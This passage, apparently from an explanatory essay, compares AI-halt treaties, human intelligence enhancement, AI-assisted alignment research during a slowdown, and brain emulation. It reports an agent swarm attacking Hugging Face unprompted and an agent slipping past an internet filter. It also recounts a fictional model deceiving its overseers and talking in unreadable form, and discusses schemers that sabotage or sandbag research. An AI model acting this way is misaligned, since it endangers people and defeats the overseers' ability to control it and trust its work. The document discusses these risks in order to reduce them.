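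Once the Executive Council had approved an inspection of a suspected site, the country would have 24 hours to admit inspectors. Approval needs consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by letting both countries verify compliance independently with their own intelligence services. Enforcement between them would depend heavily on what those services could find out and how each government responded.

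The usual responses would be sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the United Nations Security Council. As a last resort, any member could take "protective actions" against a country or group with a dangerous project, whether or not it belonged to the coalition. These could include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Other members would agree not to treat a proportionate strike as aggression. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment and would remain a possible target.

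Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for any of this does not exist. They suggest starting with hotlines and voluntary disclosures between the United States and China, then building up to limits and inspections. But delay makes the agreement harder to design. The draft mostly controls training, because in August 2025 it wasn't clear that existing models could speed up AI research substantially. If models can do that, governments would also have to police what people use them for, which would be more intrusive. The progress in AI coding that Amodei describes makes it less safe to assume that models can't substantially speed up research.

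### When the halt could end

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest several conditions for lifting the restrictions:

- Alignment researchers have a record, several years long, of solving problems in their field.
- There is an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work.
- Strong controls exist against misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
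- A single, globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

Governments might also want answers to mass unemployment and the concentration of power. The authors think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might be too short, so they designed the agreement to last for decades if necessary.

These conditions are hard to turn into a test. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about the alchemists, a consensus among today's researchers would be weak evidence that an alignment method works. A track record with weaker systems would help, but it might not carry over to a system that could overpower its makers. Either superpower could also keep the limits in place by refusing to relax them. A halt might therefore never end unless people got better at judging the proposed solutions. This is the strongest reason to combine a halt with human enhancement.

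Yudkowsky and Soares imagine people "one or two steps" beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann. Such people might notice when they were rationalising, and stop expecting clever ideas to work when those ideas would fail. They would still make mistakes, but they wouldn't be systematically overconfident in unfamiliar fields. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "very uncertain" whether enhancement would work, and they want humanity to explore other options that don't involve AI. They would also gladly cooperate on a shutdown with people who reject enhancement altogether.

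### How much smarter, and by what means

In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, former MIRI researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen says he wants many people whose cognitive abilities are seven standard deviations above the average. Only about one person in a trillion would naturally be that far above it, so probably nobody alive is. This would be an IQ of 205, although no test measures reliably at that level. He thinks navigating the arrival of AGI safely requires solving philosophical problems, and that the present population can't solve them in the few decades available.

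If intelligence is so useful, one might ask why evolution hasn't already produced such people. Benson-Tilsen answers that evolution selected for reproduction, with limited resources. A brain that burned more energy could have seriously burdened our ancestors, but it would hardly matter to someone with plenty to eat. People can also select for intelligence much more strongly than evolution did, and may accept some loss of fertility in exchange.

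He places most of his hope in germline engineering, which means producing a child from a cell whose genome contains many variants associated with high intelligence. Researchers identify these variants by comparing the genomes and test results of many people. A polygenic score adds up the variants in one genome to predict a trait. Current scores explain more than 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, which corresponds to a correlation of about one third. A genome ten standard deviations above average on the score should therefore give an IQ about 50 points, or 3.3 standard deviations, above average.

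That is a large gain, but it is less than half of the seven standard deviations he wants for a child who would otherwise have been average. With the same ten, reaching seven would require either a score that correlates with IQ at 0.7, which would explain about half of the variation in IQ, or parents who were already exceptional. The calculation also assumes that the relationship between score and intelligence stays the same far beyond the range of any genome researchers have studied, which nobody can test in advance.

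Ordinary embryo selection would achieve much less. Parents using in vitro fertilisation can choose only among the embryos they have, and siblings' genetic scores differ less than strangers' do. With a score that explains 12 per cent of the variation in IQ, choosing the best of ten embryos would add roughly six IQ points.

Larger gains would require a laboratory to alter the genome further before creating an embryo. One method is to edit stem cells. A contributor to the forum discussion *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* thinks a few hundred edits to a single cell could produce someone smarter than anyone who has ever lived, provided that researchers know enough of the variants that cause differences in intelligence. Another method is to repeat the reshuffling of chromosomes that normally happens when the body makes eggs and sperm, keeping the best-scoring cells each time.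 Benson-Tilsen estimates that this could raise the score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000, once researchers work out how to do it in cultured cells.

The main obstacle is giving a cell the right epigenetic state, the chemical markings that help determine which genes are active. Without it, even a cell with the right genes will not develop into a healthy baby. Scientists don't fully understand what that state is or how to produce it in an altered cell.

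Editing the brain cells of adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up. Benson-Tilsen optimistically estimates that it could raise ability by at most two or three standard deviations. The editing tools are hard to deliver to the brain and can damage DNA, many cells would not receive the edits, and some of the relevant genes act only in childhood. But if the gains added to existing ability, a researcher already three standard deviations above average might reach five or six, which would be close to his target. She could also consent to the editing and would already have finished her education.

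Brain implants look further away. Nobody knows how to write a program that would help a brain with difficult philosophy, so Benson-Tilsen is more interested in using electronics to connect parts of one brain, or two people's brains. Current implants provide fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thinks a major improvement within one brain would probably take more than a million. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record. The forum contributor sets a higher standard, the bandwidth of the natural bridge between the brain's two halves, and estimates that Neuralink's devices would need about 100,000 times more bandwidth to match it. Connecting two people might take far fewer connections than improving one brain, but it isn't clear that the pair would be much better at philosophy.

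*FAQ: why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* warns that aiming for smaller gains in intelligence first may save less effort than it seems to. The FAQ argues that the hard part is finding a method that there is good reason to think raises general intelligence at all, and that such a method could probably go on to produce large gains.

### Waiting for a generation

A commenter on *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, an Effective Altruism Forum post from March 2026, objects that an enhanced child would need at least 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. If AGI arrives within 15 years, the child will still be at school. A reader of Benson-Tilsen's overview, who had researched the field for a few years before moving to AI alignment, raised a similar objection. This reader thought germline engineering could do a lot over several generations but saw nowhere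 near enough time for even one.

Advocates answer first that AGI may take longer than most people in AI safety think. Benson-Tilsen considers it more likely than not to be over 20 years away, and the forum post argues that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk if AGI is 40 or 50 years away. Recent progress in AI makes these timelines difficult to rely on. Advocates' second answer is to gain time with a halt. Benson-Tilsen argues that a delay is useful only if it leads to a way out, and he thinks enhanced people could provide one.

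The delay would have to be long. If scientists took ten years to solve the epigenetic problem and test the method, and the first children needed 25 years to grow up and train, those children would start work 35 years into the halt. They would then need time to solve alignment. Greenblatt estimated a delay of about ten years under strong international cooperation. That could be long enough for the biological research, but the halt could end before the first enhanced child finished primary school. Adult gene editing might fit into a halt of that length if the technique worked, but its expected gains are smaller.

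### Enhanced people or emulated ones

Germline engineering and emulation both keep a human mind at the centre of the research, but they need different scientific advances, which may not come. Germline engineering copies patterns found in existing people, so its developers can predict that a genome will tend to produce a more intelligent person without understanding how that person's brain works. An emulation project has to understand neurons well enough to rebuild their behaviour in software. Like the commenters on davidad's plan, Benson-Tilsen worries about the brain's slower processes, and he thinks scientists know little about those that take longer than about five seconds.

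He also expects enhanced people to keep human values more reliably, because their brains would grow and learn in the ordinary way. Programmers building an emulation would have to fill gaps in their knowledge by trying things until the software worked, and the result might think well but care about different things. He considers the older structures beneath the cortex especially risky to emulate, because they have a lot to do with values and are harder to model, as they vary more from place to place. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly describe humans as "pre-aligned". They accept that a team of geniuses might seize power, and they would enhance people slowly, choose visibly altruistic ones and put them in well-designed institutions.

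Once emulation works, it is faster than enhancement, because each enhanced child has to be raised individually and then thinks at ordinary human speed. But the slower pace of enhancement would give other people years to notice if something was going wrong, since an enhanced person can't make a thousand copies of herself overnight and the size of her skull limits how much brain she can add.

Mistakes are also easier to reverse in software, because an emulation's operators can restart from a saved copy. A child cannot consent to germline engineering or undo it later, and she may pass the changes on. In *SFF's HSEE grant round: human intelligence amplification*, Benson-Tilsen acknowledges that reproductive methods are harder to improve by repeated trials than engineering methods. He still favours them because he thinks they are likely to work and because the same technology could reduce the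 risk of disease, which gives people a reason to develop it whatever they think about AI. He considers the reproductive approach the most politically contentious, however.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, questions whether smarter people would improve the situation. He expects them to do better alignment research, but also better research on making AI systems more powerful. If both speed up, the world may be in much the same position as before. He adds that enhanced people would still be far from superintelligent, so they would need years for their ideas to build on one another and would benefit from experimental data that also takes years to collect. He therefore wants long alignment projects to start now, whether or not anyone pursues enhancement.

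In a discussion with Byrnes, Benson-Tilsen argued that a treaty, professional norms and social stigma could plausibly delay AGI significantly, though not forever. He accepted that nobody can stop people from thinking about algorithms, but thought they could become afraid to share what they found. If so, enhanced researchers would find it much easier to build a career in alignment than in capabilities. Byrnes thought such broad restrictions were extremely unlikely.

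Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of enhanced people suggests another reply, which is that someone better at recognising a bad plan should also be less willing to build a superintelligence she can't control. But understanding the danger doesn't always keep people out of a race. Scher and colleagues cite Elon Musk, who has called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation and has indicated that he is taking part in the race because it would go on without him. An enhanced researcher with an untrustworthy rival might reason the same way.

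Byrnes's objection is strongest if people pursue enhancement without a halt. Under an effective halt, the law would hold back capabilities research while alignment research continued, so greater intelligence could favour safety. The halt would be weakest against small, secret groups working on new algorithms with ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues already expect such groups to be hard to detect, and a few enhanced members could make them much more dangerous. Governments would need to be able to find these groups by the time the first enhanced children grew up.

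## The case for slowing down near the frontier and using AI researchers

A halt long enough to raise enhanced researchers could last 35 years or more, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for the halt they propose does not exist. Advocates of a slowdown would instead let development continue until AI systems can do alignment research well, then slow it for only months or years while those systems do much of that research.

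On this view, people may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They have to produce one generation of AI researchers that they can trust and that are about as good as the best human researchers. Those systems would then work out how to make a slightly more capable generation trustworthy, and so on. Yudkowsky and Soares think any system able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. Advocates of a slowdown can reply that there may be a period when AI systems can do valuable research but can't yet escape close supervision. That period might be very short if development continues at full speed, and a slowdown would lengthen it.

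### What Amodei and the laboratories' employees ask for

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A day later, the blogger thezvi counted 1,224 signatures and reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed it (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The signatories write that AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that nobody can easily predict how much this would speed up progress. According to Fortune (2026), they say the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

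The signatories want governments and companies to be able to slow down if they later decide to, but as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out, they don't call for a stop or a pause. They went to the government because no company or country can slow the whole field by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem among the companies, where many people think a slowdown may soon be necessary but no laboratory can risk being the only one to slow down.

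In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) went further in September, saying that companies must slow down. His first reason is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second is that in July, during a test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar motives could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet.

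He thinks "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for alignment. He saw little sense in the pause that others proposed in 2023, because models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argues that current models can teach researchers a great deal about how alignment succeeds and fails.

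According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, the co-founder would use the time to run the laboratories more carefully, align models with human values, test them for longer, and study what happens inside them, which is called interpretability. Much of this work is on real systems and has to wait for training runs and tests, so extra calendar time helps in a way that faster thinking alone does not.

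Amodei proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators roughly the access of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* notes that this would include a waiver from antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.
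3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. For China he sets out four levels of agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step without waiting for its competitors.

### Spending a lead

A company that is ahead can also slow down without an agreement, by using its lead time for safety work. Greenblatt's four plans, which allow from about ten years to almost no time, differ mainly in who is willing to make sacrifices for the delay.

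In Plan A, governments cooperate, so developers can slow down without falling behind. They can advance in small steps and spend years studying systems near the level of human experts. In Plan B, the United States government treats a longer American lead as a national security priority, and companies spend part of that lead on safety. Plan C depends on the leading company alone. With only two to nine months, it has to choose carefully when to slow down and would probably rely heavily on AI labour. In Plan D, the company won't give up much of its lead, and a small group of concerned employees looks for safety measures that need few enough resources for managers to accept.

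Greenblatt intends each plan for a different situation. A safety team can't choose Plan A if governments won't cooperate, so it also has to prepare for less favourable cases. He expects the risk of an AI takeover to rise with each successive plan.

Plan C needs an unusual company. The version in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that the leader is responsible and will make large sacrifices, such as slowing down for several months. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* considers what outcomes such a company, which it calls Magma, should aim for. Magma might automate both AI development and safety work so that its human technical staff could retire, join other developers in a coordinated pause of more than about four months, or willingly let a competitor overtake it. The last outcome matters because a company that insists on staying ahead can't use up its whole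 lead by slowing down.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports Amodei's statement that Anthropic held back its model Mythos from February to June 2026 and probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is within the range of Plan C. But a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research, so Anthropic may still have made progress during those four months.

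### A worked scenario

*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, shows how a late slowdown might unfold. OpenBrain, an invented American company, has automated most of its research with a system called Agent-4. Its safety staff find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, while a Chinese competitor is only months behind. In one of the story's two endings, the company continues at full speed and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the committee overseeing the project votes to slow down.

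Copies of Agent-4 have been exchanging information in a form that people can't read, so OpenBrain begins the slowdown by cutting off their shared memory and making them write to each other in English. Investigators can then question copies separately and compare their answers. They find that Agent-4 has been deceiving them, shut it down and go back to an older, weaker system.

OpenBrain brings in outside alignment experts and builds a new series of models that reason in plain English, which makes deception much easier to catch. The first of these is less capable than Agent-4, so the company gives up some progress as well as time. It can do this because the American government protects its lead over China by transferring computing power to it from other companies. The trusted models help design their successors, and the company reaches superintelligence a few months later.

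This ending happens only if the staff notice the problem while they can still shut the system down, the older model is safe enough to use, models that reason in English are good enough to compete, and a few months are enough to solve the remaining problems. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that the ending rests on optimistic assumptions about alignment and is not a recommendation. The group has since published its own positive plan, which thezvi presents in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The plan shares its name with Greenblatt's Plan A and relies on an international deal to slow AI down.

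### Why AI researchers and not emulations

The simplest reason to prefer AI researchers is that they already exist, so they can start work on the first day of a slowdown. Suppose superintelligence is three years away and a slowdown adds two more. By the formula in the first section, emulations with a speed-up of 5 would have to arrive within four years to do as much work as an equally large biological team starting today. Davidad's plan aimed to produce emulations some time before 2040, with unlimited funding.

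AI systems are also cheap to copy. A company that has trained one can run many copies on hardware it already owns. Emulations would be just as easy to copy once the first one worked, but no one has yet paid for the microscopes, brain scans and simulations needed to produce it.

AI systems also keep improving, because companies release better models several times a year whether or not anyone uses them for alignment. An emulation starts with the abilities of the person it was copied from, and making it smarter would be a separate and risky project. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If AI could speed up alignment research as much, a two-year slowdown would give nearly four years of progress at the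 old rate.

METR's finding is about how fast models become more capable, but the same improvement that makes an AI researcher more useful can make it harder to supervise. The gain from using AI researchers is also limited by the share of the work left to people, which may stay large in alignment research if only people can judge whether a result is sound. Emulated researchers would relieve this bottleneck if people trusted their judgement, though whether people should trust an emulation more than an AI system is a separate dispute.

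### What has to hold before anyone can trust the work

Carlsmith examines these difficulties in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). He thinks automating this research is very important and that developers have a real chance of doing it safely but could easily fail. Plausible papers written by an AI system are useful only if people can tell which ones are right.

People can judge whether an AI system's research is sound in two ways. They can evaluate the output, by checking a proof, rerunning an experiment or looking for flaws in an argument, or they can evaluate the process that produced it, for instance by studying the system's behaviour and internal workings until they have good reason to trust what it writes. Scientists normally use both. A referee checks some of a paper's claims and takes others on trust because of who wrote it and how.

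How well this works depends on the kind of research. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which runs experiments on AI systems, from conceptual research, which includes working out how a system would behave in situations nobody can safely test. Empirical results are easier to check, as in other sciences. Conceptual work is closer to philosophy, where experts can disagree for decades with no experiment to settle the matter. A system trained to satisfy human judges might learn to write persuasive conceptual arguments, whether or not they are correct.

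Carlsmith therefore suggests automating the empirical work first. AI systems could run experiments on how to detect deception, how training shapes a model's motives and how people can supervise work they don't fully understand. If those experiments succeed, people will have better grounds for trusting the later conceptual work. This order helps only if the empirical work comes far enough before anyone builds a system that needs the conceptual answers, so a slowdown would be especially useful here.

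Scheming is a more serious problem than honest error. A scheming system pretends to cooperate while pursuing its own goals. It might insert subtle mistakes, leave a flaw in its successor's training, or deliberately do poor work while appearing to try its best. Carlsmith considers three responses: developers can try to train systems that don't scheme, catch those that do, or get useful work even from a schemer by checking its work so closely that sabotage would probably fail. Close checking is most practical for empirical research, because people and other AI systems can repeat the experiments.

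Even trustworthy AI systems could lack what they need to do good alignment research. There are few examples of excellent alignment research to train them on, particularly conceptual research, and developers may give them too little computing power or time. Capabilities research has an advantage because its success is easy to measure by whether a new model scores higher. If AI systems learn capabilities research first, the gap between capability and safety could widen during the slowdown, when the plan requires it to narrow.

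On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes a strategy for catching and fixing misalignment in early systems of this kind. Developers audit a model at several points in its training, using many methods in parallel. If they find a warning sign, such as the model pretending to share its trainers' goals, they quickly look for an approximate cause, return to an earlier stage of training and try again. They repeat this until the model seems well aligned. If it keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and explain as best they can why alignment looks so difficult.

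Retraining models that fail alignment audits suits a slowdown because each attempt takes time. The risk is that developers keep retraining until a model passes the audits without being aligned. Using many different audits makes that less likely, but nobody knows how much this helps when the model understands how the audits work.

### How well AI researchers do so far

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Anthropic considers AI systems reliable at reducing such failures, and the work covered ten of them. It also involved 28 human researchers, but Anthropic doesn't claim to have compared people and AI systems directly, so the result doesn't show that AI systems outperform human experts.

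Ten is a small number, and the task is favourable because once somebody has identified a failure, researchers can measure how often it happens before and after a proposed fix. Carlsmith expects this kind of empirical work to be the easiest to check. The result is weak evidence about whether AI systems could discover a failure nobody was looking for, or predict how a much more capable model would behave. But it suggests that developers could already use AI labour for part of what Amodei wants to do with an extra year.

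Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on less structured work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't simply recall the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the results and rejected them in both cases. A further run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had much the same outcome.

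Two case studies can't establish how often this happens, and both questions came from machine learning in general rather than alignment specifically. But the results are consistent with Carlsmith's worry, because the agents could build and run things but fell short when experts judged the research as a whole. People can discard bad results in a field with good experts, but they might keep them in parts of alignment where experts disagree about what a good result looks like.

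OpenAI describes a similar division of labour in *Research acceleration* (September 2026). The company says it has achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that completes well-defined tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set research priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. OpenAI made these measurements itself, and they concern AI research in general. The company aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

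The strongest version of the slowdown case is that AI can already do much of the engineering and some well-defined safety work, and is improving fast enough that a year or two near the frontier would make a large difference. This doesn't require AI to be able to do alignment research alone already. Emulation has not yet produced comparable results.

### What the laboratories paused in 2026

Companies slowed parts of their work during 2026, for reasons ranging from government orders to caution. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials raised concerns about its abilities. These measures restricted who could use the models but didn't necessarily slow research inside the companies.

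The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI and Anthropic to pause some development. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, OpenAI paused training on GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, for just over two weeks before releasing it to a limited set of users. It also held back its largest planned training run while it added new safeguards. Anthropic, whose models had caused less severe incidents of the same kind, halted outside cybersecurity tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

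OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent got past a filter on its internet access during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI ended the run and said it would pause all other training and testing of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. It planned to resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported a few days later that the company had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its set limits in internal tests.

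Anthropic's delay in the autumn was different because no incident prompted it. The company moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of data. The Straits Times reports that the delay of at least six weeks let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Anthropic also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones. Amodei said he would extend the pretraining delay if he was not satisfied with the progress by January.

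Better security directly supports a slowdown, since a rival that steals a model doesn't have to develop its own. But the number of issues fixed doesn't show how serious they were or whether Anthropic's models became better aligned.

Outsiders also have trouble checking such a delay. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining begins. It still believes the company moved something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences. Meanwhile, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and two more models in November.

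Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem, and METR agreed in October to assess Anthropic's models and safety practices. But thezvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators all the promised access. Even a well-meaning company has trade secrets to protect, and letting outsiders see everything is expensive and inconvenient.

### How much time a speed limit would add

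In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) turned the general idea into proposals for legislation in November. Companies would have to assess their models' risks, submit the models to outside tests and admit embedded evaluators. Two further principles concern speed: a limit on AI systems improving their successors, and a way to govern the pace of the frontier as a whole.

Under the speed limit, a company that developed a significantly more capable model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. During those two weeks, its newest model can still work on alignment, safety and security. The rule is a small version of the whole slowdown strategy, since the best AI researcher briefly works on safety and not on capabilities. The rule's effect depends heavily on where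 the company draws the line between the two, because methods that make a model follow instructions more reliably also make it more useful.

Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, used a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay these rules would cause. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results, which he describes as highly uncertain:

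| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland's assumptions for the longer period favor the policy, because he has it begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. The delays are short because people and older models continue the research during each waiting period. This effect is stronger for Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay, which puts back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days in Lifland's model, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The staff who moved to security still had six weeks to work on it, so the delay may have helped more by changing what people worked on than by adding calendar time.

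The estimates also explain why Anthropic would adopt a two-week period by itself but ask lawmakers to require two or three months. A company that observed the longer period alone might fall two to five months behind, which could erase a company's entire lead in Greenblatt's Plan C. If the law bound every American competitor, the company would lose ground only to foreign ones.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the voluntary version hopelessly short. He compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver needed to stop. After Amodei's second essay, he revised the lower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). He supposes, optimistically, that six more generations of Claude models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous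 level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total twelve weeks, even if nothing else advanced in the meantime.

Advocates also disagree about what a speed limit should measure. Amodei would let the government block the training or use of a model whose safety has not kept up with its abilities. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Amodei's approach targets safety directly, but somebody has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and the science of doing so is immature. A cap on computing power is easier to state and check, but companies could get around it by finding more efficient methods. The New Indian Express adds that satellites could count missiles for the arms-control treaties Amodei takes as a model, but they can't show whether the AI in a data centre is training its successor or answering users' questions.

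The deepest disagreement is over how much time alignment needs. Amodei thinks that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he rejects a pause as neither feasible nor desirable. His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country, since the concern about authoritarian states would then no longer apply. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* similarly asks critics of restraint what they would think if they took the risk seriously.

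Lifland doesn't believe that researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI systems speeding up their work. He thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so probably an international agreement. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate one. He would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could go without losing.

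## When emulations could exist, what they would cost and how fast they would run

AI researchers could start work on the first day of a slowdown, but an emulated researcher can't start until neuroscientists have finished two difficult jobs. They have to scan her brain, recording how its neurons connect and which molecules sit at the connections, and learn the rules by which neurons respond to signals and change with experience. The scan alone would be a detailed picture of a brain that doesn't do anything, and neuroscientists who knew only the rules could at best build a generic human brain, without the particular researcher's skills and motives.

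### Scanning the wiring and learning the rules

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. No known method can image synapses throughout a living brain, so the brain has to be scanned after death. Technicians preserve it with chemicals, cut it into very thin slices and photograph each slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software then traces every neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole human brain at a resolution of ten nanometres would fill at least two zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives, before compression.

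Electron microscopes show the shapes of cells but very little of their chemistry. Two synapses that look alike may behave differently because they contain different receptors, the proteins that detect incoming signals. Expansion microscopy helps distinguish them. Technicians swell the tissue in a gel until synapses are visible under an ordinary light microscope, and they can attach fluorescent labels to chosen proteins.

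To learn the rules, researchers need recordings from living neurons, which are harder to get than images of dead ones. Researchers can take years to image a dead brain. A live brain moves, light doesn't penetrate far into it, and every electrode does some damage. Zanichelli and colleagues found no experiment on any animal that had recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons at once with enough detail to see single cells firing. Recordings alone may not be enough, because many different models can fit the same recording. Researchers also have to switch particular neurons on and off and see what happens to the rest.

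Nobody expects to record a whole human brain this way in the foreseeable future. Researchers instead plan to learn how structure relates to activity in small animals, where they can measure both, and then use that relation to infer how a human neuron behaves from its shape, connections and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge.

### Why a frozen brain cannot do research

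The rules that govern slower changes in the brain are harder to study. Biologists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to its inputs over a few milliseconds. Synapses also strengthen and weaken, with some changes fading in seconds and others lasting for hours or longer. Over days and weeks, neurons grow new synapses and lose old ones. Most brain models leave out the slow changes and keep the connections fixed as they were in the scan.

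A person emulated this way might be able to think for a few seconds or minutes, because ongoing electrical activity can hold a thought for a short time. She would then lose the thought, so she would forget the start of a long proof before she reached the end. She could write notes to herself, but she wouldn't remember them the next time she read them, and she would never get better at the subject. Every idea would have to fit into one short stretch of attention, so speeding her up would achieve little unless people can split research into small independent tasks, as factored cognition assumes.

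Adding the slow learning rules is difficult because high-resolution imaging destroys the tissue, so researchers can't image the same synapse at that resolution before and after an animal learns something. They can instead grow many similar neurons in dishes, stimulate them and stop the experiment at different times. Each batch takes one to three months to mature. A million measurements might cost about $100 million, and a hundred million might cost $5 billion to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many measurements are needed or whether neurons in a dish learn as they would in a brain.

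Small errors in the rules could matter a lot. Antidepressants, sleep loss and minor genetic differences all affect people's mood or learning while leaving them able to hold a conversation. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might pass a one-hour interview but become less like the original person over a month, so a project would have to test it for as long as it meant to use it. The rules are probably much the same in everybody, so a project might have to work out most of them only once, though it would need a new scan for each person.

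### Worms, fish, flies and mice

Progress on emulating small animals is mixed. The table draws on the report by Zanichelli and colleagues and on Schons's plain-language version of it in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Share recorded at once | Models so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete | About 50% | Simple movement in a simulated body |
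| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | Imaged, with tracing under way | About 80% | Swimming in response to what it sees |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Complete brains of both sexes | About 1% | A simplified whole brain that predicts parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex | 1 to 2% | Cortex, with inferred wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | One cubic millimetre of cortex, barely checked | Close to zero | Whole brain, with guessed wiring |

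People who doubt that emulation will work usually point to the worm C. elegans. Biologists published its wiring diagram in 1986, and forty years later nobody has built a convincing digital version. Maximilian Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), answers that researchers never had the data to set the model's parameters. A computer chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple digital neurons, more than six times the worm's 302. But researchers have recorded less than a third of the worm's neurons while it moves freely, because it twists and swings its head so quickly as it crawls. This answer fairly defends the field's competence, but it also means that a complete wiring diagram wasn't enough to emulate even a nervous system this small.

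The most useful new data may come from a zebrafish larva. Researchers at Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it performed tasks, then scanned its brain. Once they finish tracing the neurons, modellers can check directly how much of the recorded activity follows from the wiring. The work has cost more than $10 million since 2019, and the larva has roughly a millionth as many neurons as a person.

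In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the fruit fly brain that gives every neuron in a real wiring diagram a very simple rule for when to fire. When they sent it simulated sugar signals, activity spread to neurons that real flies use for feeding. This is strong evidence that the wiring alone can predict a lot. But the researchers kept most of the model's neurons silent so that they wouldn't interfere, and the model could not fly, learn or court a mate.

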